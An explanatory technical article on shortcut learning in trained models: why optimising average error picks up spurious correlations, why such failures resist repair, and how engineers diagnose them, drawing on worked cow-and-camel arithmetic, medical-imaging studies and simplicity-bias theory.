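# Failures of learned models that outlast engineering fixes: learned correlations, repair and safety arguments

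## What a trained model learns and why some failures outlast a fix

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose rule for producing answers is fitted to examples rather than written by a programmer. The fitting procedure searches for a rule that reproduces the answers in the data, and it picks up whatever predicts those answers, whether or not it has anything to do with why they are right. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to combine this with how common pneumonia was there.

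Some failures of learned models survive redesign, retraining and patching. An engineer who finds one has to trace it to its source and try the available repairs. If part of the failure remains, someone must measure it, contain it and argue whether the risk is acceptable.

### Training as a search for low average error

The most basic form of machine learning is supervised learning. It starts from a training set: inputs, such as photographs, each with a label that gives the right answer. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, describes what follows as a process of selection. A designer fixes a set of candidate rules, for instance every possible setting of the numerical weights in a neural network. A loss function puts a price on each mistake. The algorithm then looks for the rule h with the lowest average loss over the n examples:

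average loss of h = (1/n) × [loss(h(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here x₁ is the first input, h(x₁) is the rule's answer to it, and y₁ is the label. In the simplest case the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the share of mistakes. The designer can also assign a larger loss to some mistakes than to others. Seldin's example is a fire alarm for a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where a missed fire costs the whole house and a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner for calling out the fire brigade. Both loss functions depend only on the answer and the label, not on how the rule arrived at the answer.

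A low average loss in training is a guide to performance on new cases only if they come in the same mix as the training examples. A distribution shift is a difference between the mix of cases a model was trained on and the mix it meets in use. Ordinary testing does not expose this problem, because engineers usually shuffle their data before setting part of it aside as a test set, which gives the test set the same mix as the training set. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that this shuffling is something people do to the data, not something that happens in nature. Shuffling also destroys the information about how the data change from one source to another, which would reveal an unstable pattern.

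### Correlation, cause and intervention

Two quantities are correlated when knowing one helps to predict the other. In an example of Seldin's, boxers typically do not wear glasses, so a model can predict that someone who boxes has reasonable eyesight. But boxing lessons will not improve anyone's eyesight. Sending a person to boxing lessons is an intervention, which means deliberately changing one quantity while leaving the rest as they were. The effect of an intervention depends on the causal structure, meaning which quantities bring about which others, whereas a rule that minimises average loss needs only the correlations.

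A cue is any feature of the input that a model can use to predict the answer. A spurious correlation is an association in the data, between a cue and the right answer, that can disappear when conditions change. A shortcut is a decision rule a model has learned that relies on a spurious correlation. A data set can contain a spurious correlation that a particular model does not use.

Whether a correlation counts as spurious depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of sorting birds into land birds and water birds. A watery background is a spurious cue if the goal is to judge the bird by its own characteristics. If the goal were to sort by habitat, the background would be the relevant cue. Even a correlation that is perfect in the data can be spurious. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from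 those that data collection creates. Water birds do spend more time near water, but a photographer's signature that appears only on the water-bird pictures is an accident of sampling. More careful sampling would remove the correlation with the signature, but the correlation with water would remain.

Unlike an overfitted rule, which works on the training examples but fails on new examples from the same source, a shortcut works on both, so an ordinary test set does not catch it. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with this arrangement, but its performance fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location rather than shape. At least three rules fit the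 original pictures equally well (shape, location, and the number of white pixels), and no test on pictures of the same kind could have distinguished them.

Their paper grouped many such failures under the name shortcut learning and listed several older names for it. One is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in early twentieth-century Germany. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Hans relied on involuntary cues in his trainer's body language and could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face. The comparison is apt because Hans gave right answers, so people could discover his reliance on cues only by removing them, not by counting how often he was right.

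Researchers have not settled on a term for a model's reliance on spurious correlations. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares correction methods that were developed under different names, and describes this reliance as a current danger to patients and to safety. *SPELUNKA* (2026) notes that newer models that process images together with text remain prone to spurious correlations, and presents a method for finding unexpected associations in them.

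### Cows, camels and the best available rule

The standard illustration is a thought experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues. Most photographs of cows in a training set show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network trained on them fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) explains that this rule is attractive because background colour is a very easy signal and using it "barely hurts the loss". In some cases, following the background can even be the best rule available.

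A hypothetical model has only two cues, background and shape, for telling cows from camels in 1,000 photographs of each animal. The background matches the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels) in 95% of the photographs. The shape, as far as the model can read it, indicates the right animal in 90%, and errors about shape are independent of the background. Each cue can be right or wrong, so the photographs fall into four kinds.

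| Background | Shape reads as | Cows | Camels | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | Cow | 855 | 5 | Cow |
| Grass | Camel | 95 | 45 | Cow |
| Sand | Cow | 45 | 95 | Camel |
| Sand | Camel | 5 | 855 | Camel |

In the two middle rows, the shape and the background suggest different animals. When the shape looks like a camel and the background is grass, the animal is a cow in 95 photographs and a camel in 45, so the rule with the fewest mistakes answers "cow". By the same count, it answers "camel" for a cow-like shape on sand. In every row, the best answer is the one the background suggests.

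Log-odds give the same result in a form that also works for other numbers. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. When two cues err independently and the two animals are equally common, the log-odds from the cues add. A grassy background gives odds of 0.95 to 0.05 in favour of a cow, which is 19 to 1, and ln 19 is about 2.94. A cow-like shape gives 0.90 to 0.10, or 9 to 1, and ln 9 is about 2.20. If both cues point to a cow, the total is 5.14, which corresponds to a probability of 99.4%. If they disagree, the total is 0.75 in favour of the animal the background indicates, so the best predictor still chooses that animal, with a probability of 68%, and shape affects only its confidence.

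Neural-network training usually minimises cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the probability a model assigns to the right label and heavily penalises confident mistakes. *Complexity Matters* (2024) proves that, for a model given only the spurious cue, cross-entropy is lowest when the size of the output equals ln(λ/(1−λ)), where λ is the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label. For λ = 0.95, that is ln 19.

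The background rule is right on 95% of the training photographs. It scores 0% on animals against the wrong background, and 50%, no better than chance, when backgrounds are randomised so that grass and sand are equally likely behind either animal. A rule that used only shape would score 90% in all three situations, because its mistakes don't depend on the background. Training to minimise average error still favours the background rule, because it is five percentage points more accurate on the training photographs.

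Average accuracy doesn't show which cases a model gets wrong. A group is the set of cases that share one combination of right answer and cue, such as cows on sand. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Cows on sand make up 50 of the 2,000 photographs. The background rule gets all of them wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%, compared with 90% for the shape rule. A model's stated probabilities are not much of a warning either. With random backgrounds, the predictor that was optimal in training still reports 99.4% confidence when the cues agree, but is right 90% of the time. When they disagree, it reports 68% confidence and is right 10% of the time.

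The result depends on which cue is more reliable in the training data. The model follows the background if it matches the animal more often than shape does, which here means in more than 90% of photographs. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021), which turned the thought experiment into a formal test problem, uses match rates of 95%, 97% and 99%, all above that threshold. Arjovsky and colleagues imagined 80% in one country and 90% in another. Pooled in equal parts, these give a match rate of 85%, or log-odds of about 1.73. The model would then follow a shape cue that is right 90% of the time whenever the two cues disagreed. *Freeze then Train* (2022) proves a similar condition in a simplified setting, where training on average error is guaranteed to yield adequate features only when the relevant cue is less noisy than the spurious one.

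The percentages show that a network can learn a shortcut even when its training has no defect. They do not describe any actual classifier, because a real photograph contains more than two cues and a real network may read shape far better than this one.

### Why this differs from a software bug

In the example, the labels were correct, the code ran as intended, and the optimiser found the rule with the fewest mistakes. That rule fails on beaches even though it is the optimum of the stated objective. More photographs from the same source would not help, because doubling the collection doubles every count in the table and leaves the ratio of 95 to 45 unchanged. Geirhos and colleagues likewise found in their review of the field that opportunities for shortcuts do not disappear when a data set grows by orders of magnitude.

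An ordinary bug might swap the two names in the program that displays the model's answers, so that it prints "camel" whenever the model's output is "cow". A programmer can find the line, correct it and run the tests again, and every photograph that failed for this reason will pass. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that any gap between expected and actual output indicates a bug in ordinary software. A wrong answer from a network does not necessarily indicate one, because nobody can guarantee that a network will classify everything correctly. *Arachne* (2019), which presents a method for repairing trained networks by searching for better weights, leaves open whether "fault" is the right word. People commit faults when they write code, but a network's misbehaviour emerges from training, and its developers expect some of it.

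Retesting can also mislead. Suppose an engineer replaces the background rule with the shape rule, which is the repair needed for cows on beaches. On the original 2,000 photographs, 90 that used to fail now pass (the 45 cows on sand and 45 camels on grass with a correctly read shape), but 190 that used to pass now fail. Measured accuracy drops from 95% to 90%, so a team that judged the change by its usual test would reject it.

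Repairs show a similar gap between code and trained models. For *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), researchers collected 89 faulty programs for building and training networks from a question-and-answer site for programmers. In 60 of them, they reproduced the reported bug, a mistake in code that someone had written, and they repaired all 60.

Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, had more difficulty repairing a trained network at Fujitsu. The network sorted photographs of cars into seven classes, on a data set of 10,186 images. They tried to correct its mistakes on particular kinds of picture by adjusting a small number of weights, without breaking any answer that had been right. Over 66 settings, with ten runs each, they succeeded for front and rear views, though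 the gain in accuracy was small. For partly hidden cars, they kept overall accuracy from falling but still broke some answers that had been right. When they allowed no breakage in either the training or the test data, they repaired almost no images, "e.g., 0 or 1".

On a larger scale, *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods for correcting trained models, from retraining on altered data to changing single neurons. No method fixed errors best while also improving accuracy and preserving robustness, fairness and backward compatibility (still getting right what the old model got right). The methods also worked less well on more complex models. Both studies cover wrong predictions of any cause, so they are evidence that trained models are hard to repair without side effects, but they do not measure how hard shortcuts in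 particular are to remove.

### Other causes, and what counts as a repair

Many failures in systems with a learned model have causes that call for a different remedy. Someone has to correct the labels if the people who labelled the photographs mistook some camels for cows, or correct the surrounding program if it applies a wrong rule, as with the swapped names. Too little data can also produce a spurious correlation. In a set of twenty photographs, every camel may happen to face left, and a model may learn to use the direction. More photographs from the same source will remove this correlation, which arose by chance, but not the link between cows and grass, which comes from where cows live and where photographers find them.

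A design-level repair changes the data, the training or the architecture to remove a failure at its source. Geirhos and colleagues mention one for the stars and moons. Their network was fully connected, so every pixel had its own weights and location was easy to use. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, could not have taken that shortcut. In the cow example, a repair has to change one of the quantities in the calculation: the match rate in the data, how reliably the model reads shape, or the objective itself.

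When a spurious cue is removed, a model can often use other cues in its place. Amazon developed a tool to pick strong job candidates from their résumés, trained it on past human decisions, and found that it preferred men. Geirhos and colleagues explain that removing applicants' names would not have fixed this, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of an all-women's college. A residual failure is one that remains after engineers have tried the available design-level repairs. The term is relative to the methods available at the time, and a better method or better data may later remove the failure.

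### The order of work

Work on a suspected shortcut begins with diagnosis, because correcting labels or code does not remove a correlation. Once engineers confirm that the model relies on a shortcut, they need to know why it learned it, because the explanation guides the repair. The arithmetic above is part of the reason, and another part is that training methods favour simple cues. Engineers can rebalance the data or change the training objective if they know the cue, and can try to train for causes instead of correlations if they don't. Language models trained on rewards need different repairs, because a reward replaces the label.

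If the failure persists through all this, someone has to decide that it cannot be designed out with the means available. The developers and operators must then estimate how often it will occur, limit the system's exposure to the conditions that trigger it, and check during use whether the fixes are still working. The results serve as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

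## Finding out whether a failure comes from a learned correlation

A wrong answer alone does not show what caused it. When a network labels a cow on a beach as a camel, it may be relying on the background. The cause could also be mislabelled training pictures or a cow too small in the frame to recognise. To find out, engineers collect and reproduce the failures, list the cues that could explain them, and measure how strongly each cue correlates with the label in the training data. They then change only the suspected cue, test the model on data where the correlation no longer holds, and rule out other causes.

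DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) took most of these steps in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2021. Several groups had reported neural networks that recognised COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy, and DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way to see what such networks relied on. Their positive images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays, taken from figures in scientific papers and from websites. Their negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. Neither source supplied both kinds, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The researchers called this near worst-case confounding. They also assembled a second data set from the Valencia region of Spain, with negative images from one hospital and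 positive images from several.

### Collecting failures and listing possible cues

To reproduce a failure, an engineer runs the same input through the model again, and then through copies trained from different random starting points. If the failure disappears in the copies, it is probably an accident of one training run. If it persists, the cause is more likely to be the data or the method, though this test doesn't show which. The engineer needs a large collection of inputs because, as Joseph Janizek told the Allen School, the University of Washington's computing school (2021), a system can seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and the problems become clear only over many. A failure can also be a recurring pattern in a model's output instead of a wrong label, like the creature words that OpenAI traced in its language models' answers.

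People who know how the data were collected are the best source of candidate cues. ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes skin-cancer images from two clinics with different cameras. One clinic mainly treated high-risk patients, while the other was a general practice with far fewer cancers. One of them also regularly placed a ruler beside the lesion. An engineer who knows this will include rulers and cameras among the candidate cues. Published cases can also suggest cues. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical images, mentions a data set in which scanner identity perfectly predicted hip fracture.

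People miss some cues when they inspect the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a later study of COVID-19 X-rays, found that differences in contrast and sharpness can act as shortcuts.

For text, a language model can draw up the list. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) gave a model a sample of unlabelled training examples and asked it for surface patterns, each with a short program that returns true or false for any text. The model proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after they removed duplicates and faulty programs. This method finds only patterns that a short program can express, so it misses cues such as topic and style, and later steps cannot test cues that are missing from the list.

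### Measuring how strongly a cue goes with the label

In the summer of 2026, ICT Health and The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* reported on G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. It examines a data set before anyone trains a model on it. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, set out the method, which gives two scores to every recorded attribute of the data, such as a patient's age or the year of an image. The first score, utility, is the amount of information the attribute carries about the label:

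utility = H(label) − H(label | attribute)

H(label) is the entropy of the label, which measures uncertainty in bits. H(label | attribute) is the uncertainty left once the attribute is known. Cows and camels are equally common in the photographs, so H(label) is 1 bit. A background that matches the animal 95% of the time leaves 0.29 bits, which gives a utility of 0.71. Shape matches 90% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits and gives a utility of 0.53. G-AUDIT also corrects the score for chance and for the number of categories.

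Detectability measures whether a model could find the attribute in the input. A network learns to predict the attribute from the image, and the score is the mutual information between its predictions and the true values. When the disease affects the image, Drenkow and colleagues train a separate predictor for each label. Otherwise, the network could use signs of the disease to predict the attribute, which would make the attribute seem more detectable than it is.

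They applied the method to a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, with the task of telling malignant from benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

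The height of an image has nothing to do with cancer, but it can indicate which camera or clinic the image came from. Drenkow and colleagues had resized all the images to the same dimensions, so the high detectability of the original height means that the pixels still carried a trace of the original format. Skin colour was moderately detectable but did not help predict the label in these data, so a model could not use it as a shortcut.

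A cue with a utility of only 0.05 may still do harm. In a balanced yes-or-no task, such a cue agrees with the label roughly 63% of the time. To estimate the possible damage, the researchers added an artificial mark that a network can hardly miss and varied how often it agreed with the label. They then tested the trained networks on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong answer. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). At the utilities found in the skin data, AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because a real cue may be harder to detect and its association with the label may not reverse.

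A strong association proves only that a shortcut is available. A genuine sign of disease would also score high on both measures, so Drenkow and colleagues treat the scores as hypotheses for someone with medical knowledge to judge. The tool's predecessor, *Data AUDIT* (2023), compared its scores with the behaviour of hundreds of trained models and found that the scores reliably identified almost imperceptible artefacts. But an audit of the data does not examine the particular model that failed.

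### Changing the cue and nothing else

Suppose a model gets all 50 cows on sand wrong. The background could be the reason, but beach photographs may also differ from pasture photographs in light, distance or camera angle. Comparing the two sets cannot separate these explanations, because the differences occur together. An intervention can separate them by replacing the sand behind each cow with grass and leaving the animal unchanged. If the model relies on the background, it will now get all 50 right, but if distance or camera angle caused the mistakes, it will still get all 50 wrong. If the edit changed only the background, only the background can explain a changed answer.

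Edits can leave traces, such as a visible seam, so the test needs a control. DeGrave and colleagues swapped laterality markers, the letters that distinguish left from right on an X-ray, between a positive and a negative image. The log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 on the positive image, which divides the odds by about 280, and rose by 13.85 on the negative image, which multiplies them by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's log-odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's log-odds more. In another test, they moved the shoulders on a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive images, and the log-odds rose by 6.57. Because these results come from single images, they show that the network responds to markers and posture, but not how often either determines the diagnosis.

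Editing text is harder, because removing a word can change the right answer. The main test of UNMASK used a task in which a model decides whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Ravuru and Srivastava measured the association between a cue and a label by the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the cue is present divided by the odds when it is absent. Words such as "never" in the second sentence are associated with contradiction, with an odds ratio of 2.86, and words that both sentences share are associated with implication. The researchers kept ten cues whose association held in two separate parts of the data.

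They then trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, and looked at examples where a cue was present but its usual label was wrong. A cue passed if a model still gave its usual label unusually often. All ten cues passed on both models. For the intervention, GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the cue while keeping the relation between the sentences, and a second language model checked the result. Removing an overlap of more than two words lowered the probability of "implies" by 15.0 percentage points on average. Removing negation lowered the probability of "contradicts" by 7.9 points.

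The edits confirmed nine of the ten cues on BERT but only six on RoBERTa. The other four had seemed to influence RoBERTa on ordinary examples, but removing them did not confirm that influence. The cue with the strongest association, a word such as "always" in the first sentence and one such as "never" in the second, was not confirmed on either model. Its odds ratio of 10.01 would have put it first for repair in a ranking by correlation.

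When several cues occurred together, GPT-4o's edits removed them together, so each figure is an upper limit on what one cue contributes. Ravuru and Srivastava also report that 94 of 100 accepted edits they audited had kept the right label.

Researchers who run an intervention should record the model's probability as well as its answer. In the log-odds calculation for cows and camels, a cow-like shape on grass gives log-odds of 5.14, or a probability of 99.4%. If an editor replaces the grass with a plain studio backdrop, only the shape's 2.20 remains, which gives a probability of 90%. The answer is "cow" both times, although the grass contributed 2.94, more than the shape did.

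Medical researchers have since built tools for such edits. *RoentMod* alters chest X-rays that show no disease so that they show one. On the altered X-rays, existing models' predictions for other diseases also rose. This result is harder to interpret than the result of swapping a marker, because some lung diseases look alike on an X-ray and part of the rise may be reasonable.

### Traces of the camera

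A model can carry information about a cue without using it. A vision encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigated why these numbers reveal how a photograph was made, including its JPEG compression and the camera model. They tested whether an encoder carries such traces by training a simple classifier to predict the settings from its output. To test whether the traces interfere with recognition, they classified photographs by their nearest neighbours in a labelled collection, first when only photographs of the correct class shared the test photograph's processing, and then when only photographs of other classes did. The content of the photographs stayed the same, so any difference in accuracy came from the processing.

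Next they manipulated the training data. They defined 22 combinations of JPEG settings and assigned one to each object class in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They then varied the share of images that received their class's setting and trained a new network on each version of the data. With no correlation, the JPEG settings could be identified from the network's output at a rate close to chance. As the correlation grew, the settings became easier to identify and interfered more with recognition. Strong correlations lowered accuracy on the original test images but raised it on test images compressed in the same pattern as the training set.

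The researchers found the same tendency with camera settings in photographs from the web. They built three training sets of 6.4 million images each, in which the association between subject and camera settings was 0.396, 0.255 or 0.166 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V). Camera settings interfered most with the networks trained on the set with the strongest association, and the networks trained on the set with the weakest association recognised subjects best. Changing the training data shows that the correlation produced the reliance, which editing an image cannot show.

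The natural correlations in ImageNet are far weaker. For JPEG settings, Stojnić and colleagues measured 0.047 in the version with about a thousand classes and 0.067 in the larger version with about 21,000. Encoders trained on the larger version were more sensitive to the settings. The two groups of encoders also differed in minor ways in their training, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

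### Testing where the association no longer holds

An edit shows that a model uses a cue, but it may not show how much this matters in practice. To find that out, engineers need cases in which the cue and the label no longer go together, and these often come from a different hospital. The networks that DeGrave and colleagues had trained on the first data set lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish X-rays. The Allen School describes this as a halving of accuracy, but the study reports AUC, on which chance is 0.5, so the loss is presumably half of the margin above chance. A network that scored a perfect 1.0 on images from its own sources would then score 0.75 on the new ones. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on their own test images and badly on the other set, although all the Spanish images came from one region.

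The pneumonia detector that Geirhos and colleagues describe shows how much a cue can contribute to a good score. According to *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), a network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems reached an AUC of 0.931 on a joint test set of new images from the same two systems, and 0.815 on images from a third. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system reached 0.861 on the joint test set. Performance was significantly worse at outside hospitals in only three of five comparisons.

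Engineers can also remove the association from their own data. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so many X-rays with that diagnosis show one. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance fell on two large collections when the researchers excluded images with drains. The Jerusalem Post describes a similar comparison, in which a skin-cancer model gave 40% more false positives when a clinician's markings were visible.

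A fall in performance at a new hospital does not show which cue the model relied on. The patients there may be sicker or healthier, and collapsed lungs without a drain may be smaller and harder to see. A stable score doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because the same shortcut can work at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at the original ones. If more men than women have the disease at both, recognising sex can improve a model's score at both. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. This is an estimate, because they did not measure how much of the half that survived at new hospitals came from cues such as sex and beam direction.

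### Ruling out other causes

A model's performance can drop at a new hospital for reasons other than a learned correlation, and DeGrave and colleagues tested the main ones. Their network might have been too complex, so they tried simpler models, down to logistic regression on ready-made image features, but the gap between old and new hospitals did not shrink. The task itself might also have changed. Images taken from scientific papers probably show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap persisted.

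This kind of elimination can rule out only the alternative explanations that someone thought of, so DeGrave and colleagues called spurious correlation the best remaining explanation. The marker swap adds direct evidence. Other failures often have more ordinary alternative explanations. Two people can independently relabel the failing cases to check for wrong labels, and an engineer can run the model outside the surrounding program to check for a fault in the code. If the correlation arose by chance in a small sample, more data from the same source will weaken it.

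### Heat maps and where they mislead

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that contributed most to a model's output. DeGrave and colleagues computed theirs with a method called Expected Gradients. For pixel i of image x, the contribution is

average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (slope of the output with respect to pixel i)

Here x′ is a reference image drawn at random from the COVID-negative training images. The program blends x′ and x in a random proportion, measures how steeply the output changes with pixel i at the blended image, and averages over many references and blends.

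Suppose a linear model's output is 3 × marker + 1 × lung opacity. The image has a marker value of 1.0 and a lung opacity of 0.6, and the references average 0.2 and 0.5. The marker contributes 3 × (1.0 − 0.2) = 2.4, and lung opacity contributes 1 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.1. Together they make 2.5, which is the difference between the output for this image (3.6) and the average output for the references (1.1).

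In the COVID-19 study, the maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted laterality markers, image corners and the diaphragm. DeGrave and colleagues used the maps to find possible cues, then tested them with the swaps. They also trained a generative network to redraw negative X-rays as positive and positive ones as negative. The network changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but frequently changed markers and image borders too.

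Inspecting thousands of maps one by one is impractical, and averaging them can hide a cue that occurs in only a few images. Suppose 80 of 1,000 camel photographs have a photographer's signature in one corner and the model relies on it there. Averaging all 1,000 maps reduces that corner's intensity to 8% of what it is in the 80. SpRAy, a 2019 method, groups similar maps, so the 80 could form their own cluster. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, note that it can reveal Clever Hans behaviour, but only after a person has inspected the clusters. Some clusters will reflect legitimate differences between images. Errors in the grouping also weaken any repair that uses the clusters as labels.

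For each image, Achara and colleagues compare the map of the model under examination with the maps of two other models. One predicts the suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex, and the other learned the original task from balanced data. After accounting for the balanced model's map, they treat regions that the examined model shares with the attribute model as evidence of a shortcut. On five data sets, grouping these regions revealed several distinct patterns with different error rates, which a single averaged map did not show. The method needs a known attribute, so it cannot find a cue that nobody suspects.

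A heat map shows which part of an image influenced a prediction, but not which property of that part the model used. Heat on the shoulders could equally reflect posture, bone density or a trace of the scanner. Cues such as compression or contrast are spread over the whole image, so a heat map can't pinpoint them. A map can also look convincing when the prediction is meaningless. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes a network trained to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoid refried beans. The network was moderately accurate, and its heat maps were spurious.

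### A checklist and some wrong conclusions

Before attributing a failure to a shortcut, an engineer should be able to answer these questions:

1. Does the failure recur on many cases and in retrained copies of the model?
2. Has someone who knows how the data came about reviewed the list of cues?
3. How many training examples combine the cue with the opposite label? If there are none, the training data cannot separate the cue from the real signal.
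4. Does changing the cue move the model's probability more than a control edit of the same size?
5. Does performance fall where the cue and the label disagree?
6. Which other causes has someone tested, and how?

An intervention can confirm that a model relies on a cue, but a person has to judge whether that reliance is legitimate. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK to a BERT model that detects toxic comments, removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering the predicted probability of toxicity by 66.8 points. Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so the developers may want the model to rely on them. The model also responded to words for religious and ethnic groups, with drops of 43 to 52 points, and the case that it learned a shortcut is much stronger there.

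The opposite mistake is to rule out a cue because a test failed to confirm it. The test did not confirm the "always" and "never" pattern for either language model, yet the average shift that Ravuru and Srivastava report for it is 7.4 points, close to the figure for negation. The pattern occurs in only 1% of the contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to show whether the models rely on it.

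A network can also make accurate predictions from unseen images that contain no real evidence for them. The networks in the knee X-ray study, which also "predicted" beer drinking, drew on differences in equipment and clinical site, according to Dartmouth Health. The researchers' attempts to eliminate these cues had only marginal success, because the networks picked up other hidden patterns instead. Removing a known cue therefore doesn't prove that a network has stopped using shortcuts, and the diagnosis has to start again with a new list of cues after each removal.

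## Working out why training settled on the correlation

In the cow and camel example, networks learned to use the background because it predicted the animal better than shape did. But networks also take shortcuts when the reliable cue is perfect and the spurious one adds no information. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) discusses CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits used to train networks to recognise blond hair. The hair in the picture fully determines the answer, so the best possible rule ignores everything else. Yet networks also rely on the person's gender, because blond men make up less than 1% of the training portraits.

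For the portraits, the best rule is already the right one, so the engineer needs to know why training did not reach it. Researchers have found several mechanisms that can act together and call for different repairs.

### Simple cues first

Most networks learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how the loss would change with each weight (the gradient), moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Networks trained this way tend to learn simple cues before complex ones, and sometimes never learn the complex ones. This tendency is called simplicity bias.

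The bias toward simple cues can be extreme. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on inputs with one simple cue and 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling all 249 complex cues in the test data left the AUC at 1.0, while scrambling the simple one cut it to chance level. The networks were large enough, and had enough data, to learn the complex cues.

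Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for small networks and data that a linear rule can separate. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extended the proof to some data that no linear rule can separate. If simplicity is the cause, keeping a second model away from the cue the first one used should help. Morwani and colleagues trained a series of models this way, and combining them made the result much more robust to random noise in the input, although that is an easier test than a reversed correlation.

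### What the XOR theorem proves

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes the whole course of training in a case simple enough for proof. Each example is a list of d numbers, all either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). The third number is the spurious cue, which equals the label except in a small share λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are random. XOR is harder to learn than the spurious cue because neither of its two numbers predicts the label on its own, so the network has to combine them, while the cue needs only a single weight.

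The network has one layer of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces the sum with zero if it is negative, and multiplies it by an output weight. The network's output is the average of these values over all neurons. Training draws new examples at every step, so the network has no fixed set to memorise.

In a very short first phase, each neuron's weight on the spurious cue takes the same sign as its output weight, so every neuron pushes the prediction towards the label the cue indicates. The weight on the cue then grows exponentially. The XOR weights also grow in proportion to their size, but the extra push that starts them is smaller by a factor of roughly √d, which is 100 for inputs of 10,000 numbers. Soon the network's answers match the spurious cue on nearly every input. Most of the training time remains, but the network's high confidence on the common examples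 now exponentially suppresses the growth of the XOR weights.

The theorem covers the case where exceptions are very rare (λ has to shrink faster than 1/ln d as d grows). Accuracy then approaches 100% on examples where the cue agrees with the label and 0% on examples where it does not. This is still true after as many training steps as the same network would need to learn XOR without the spurious cue.

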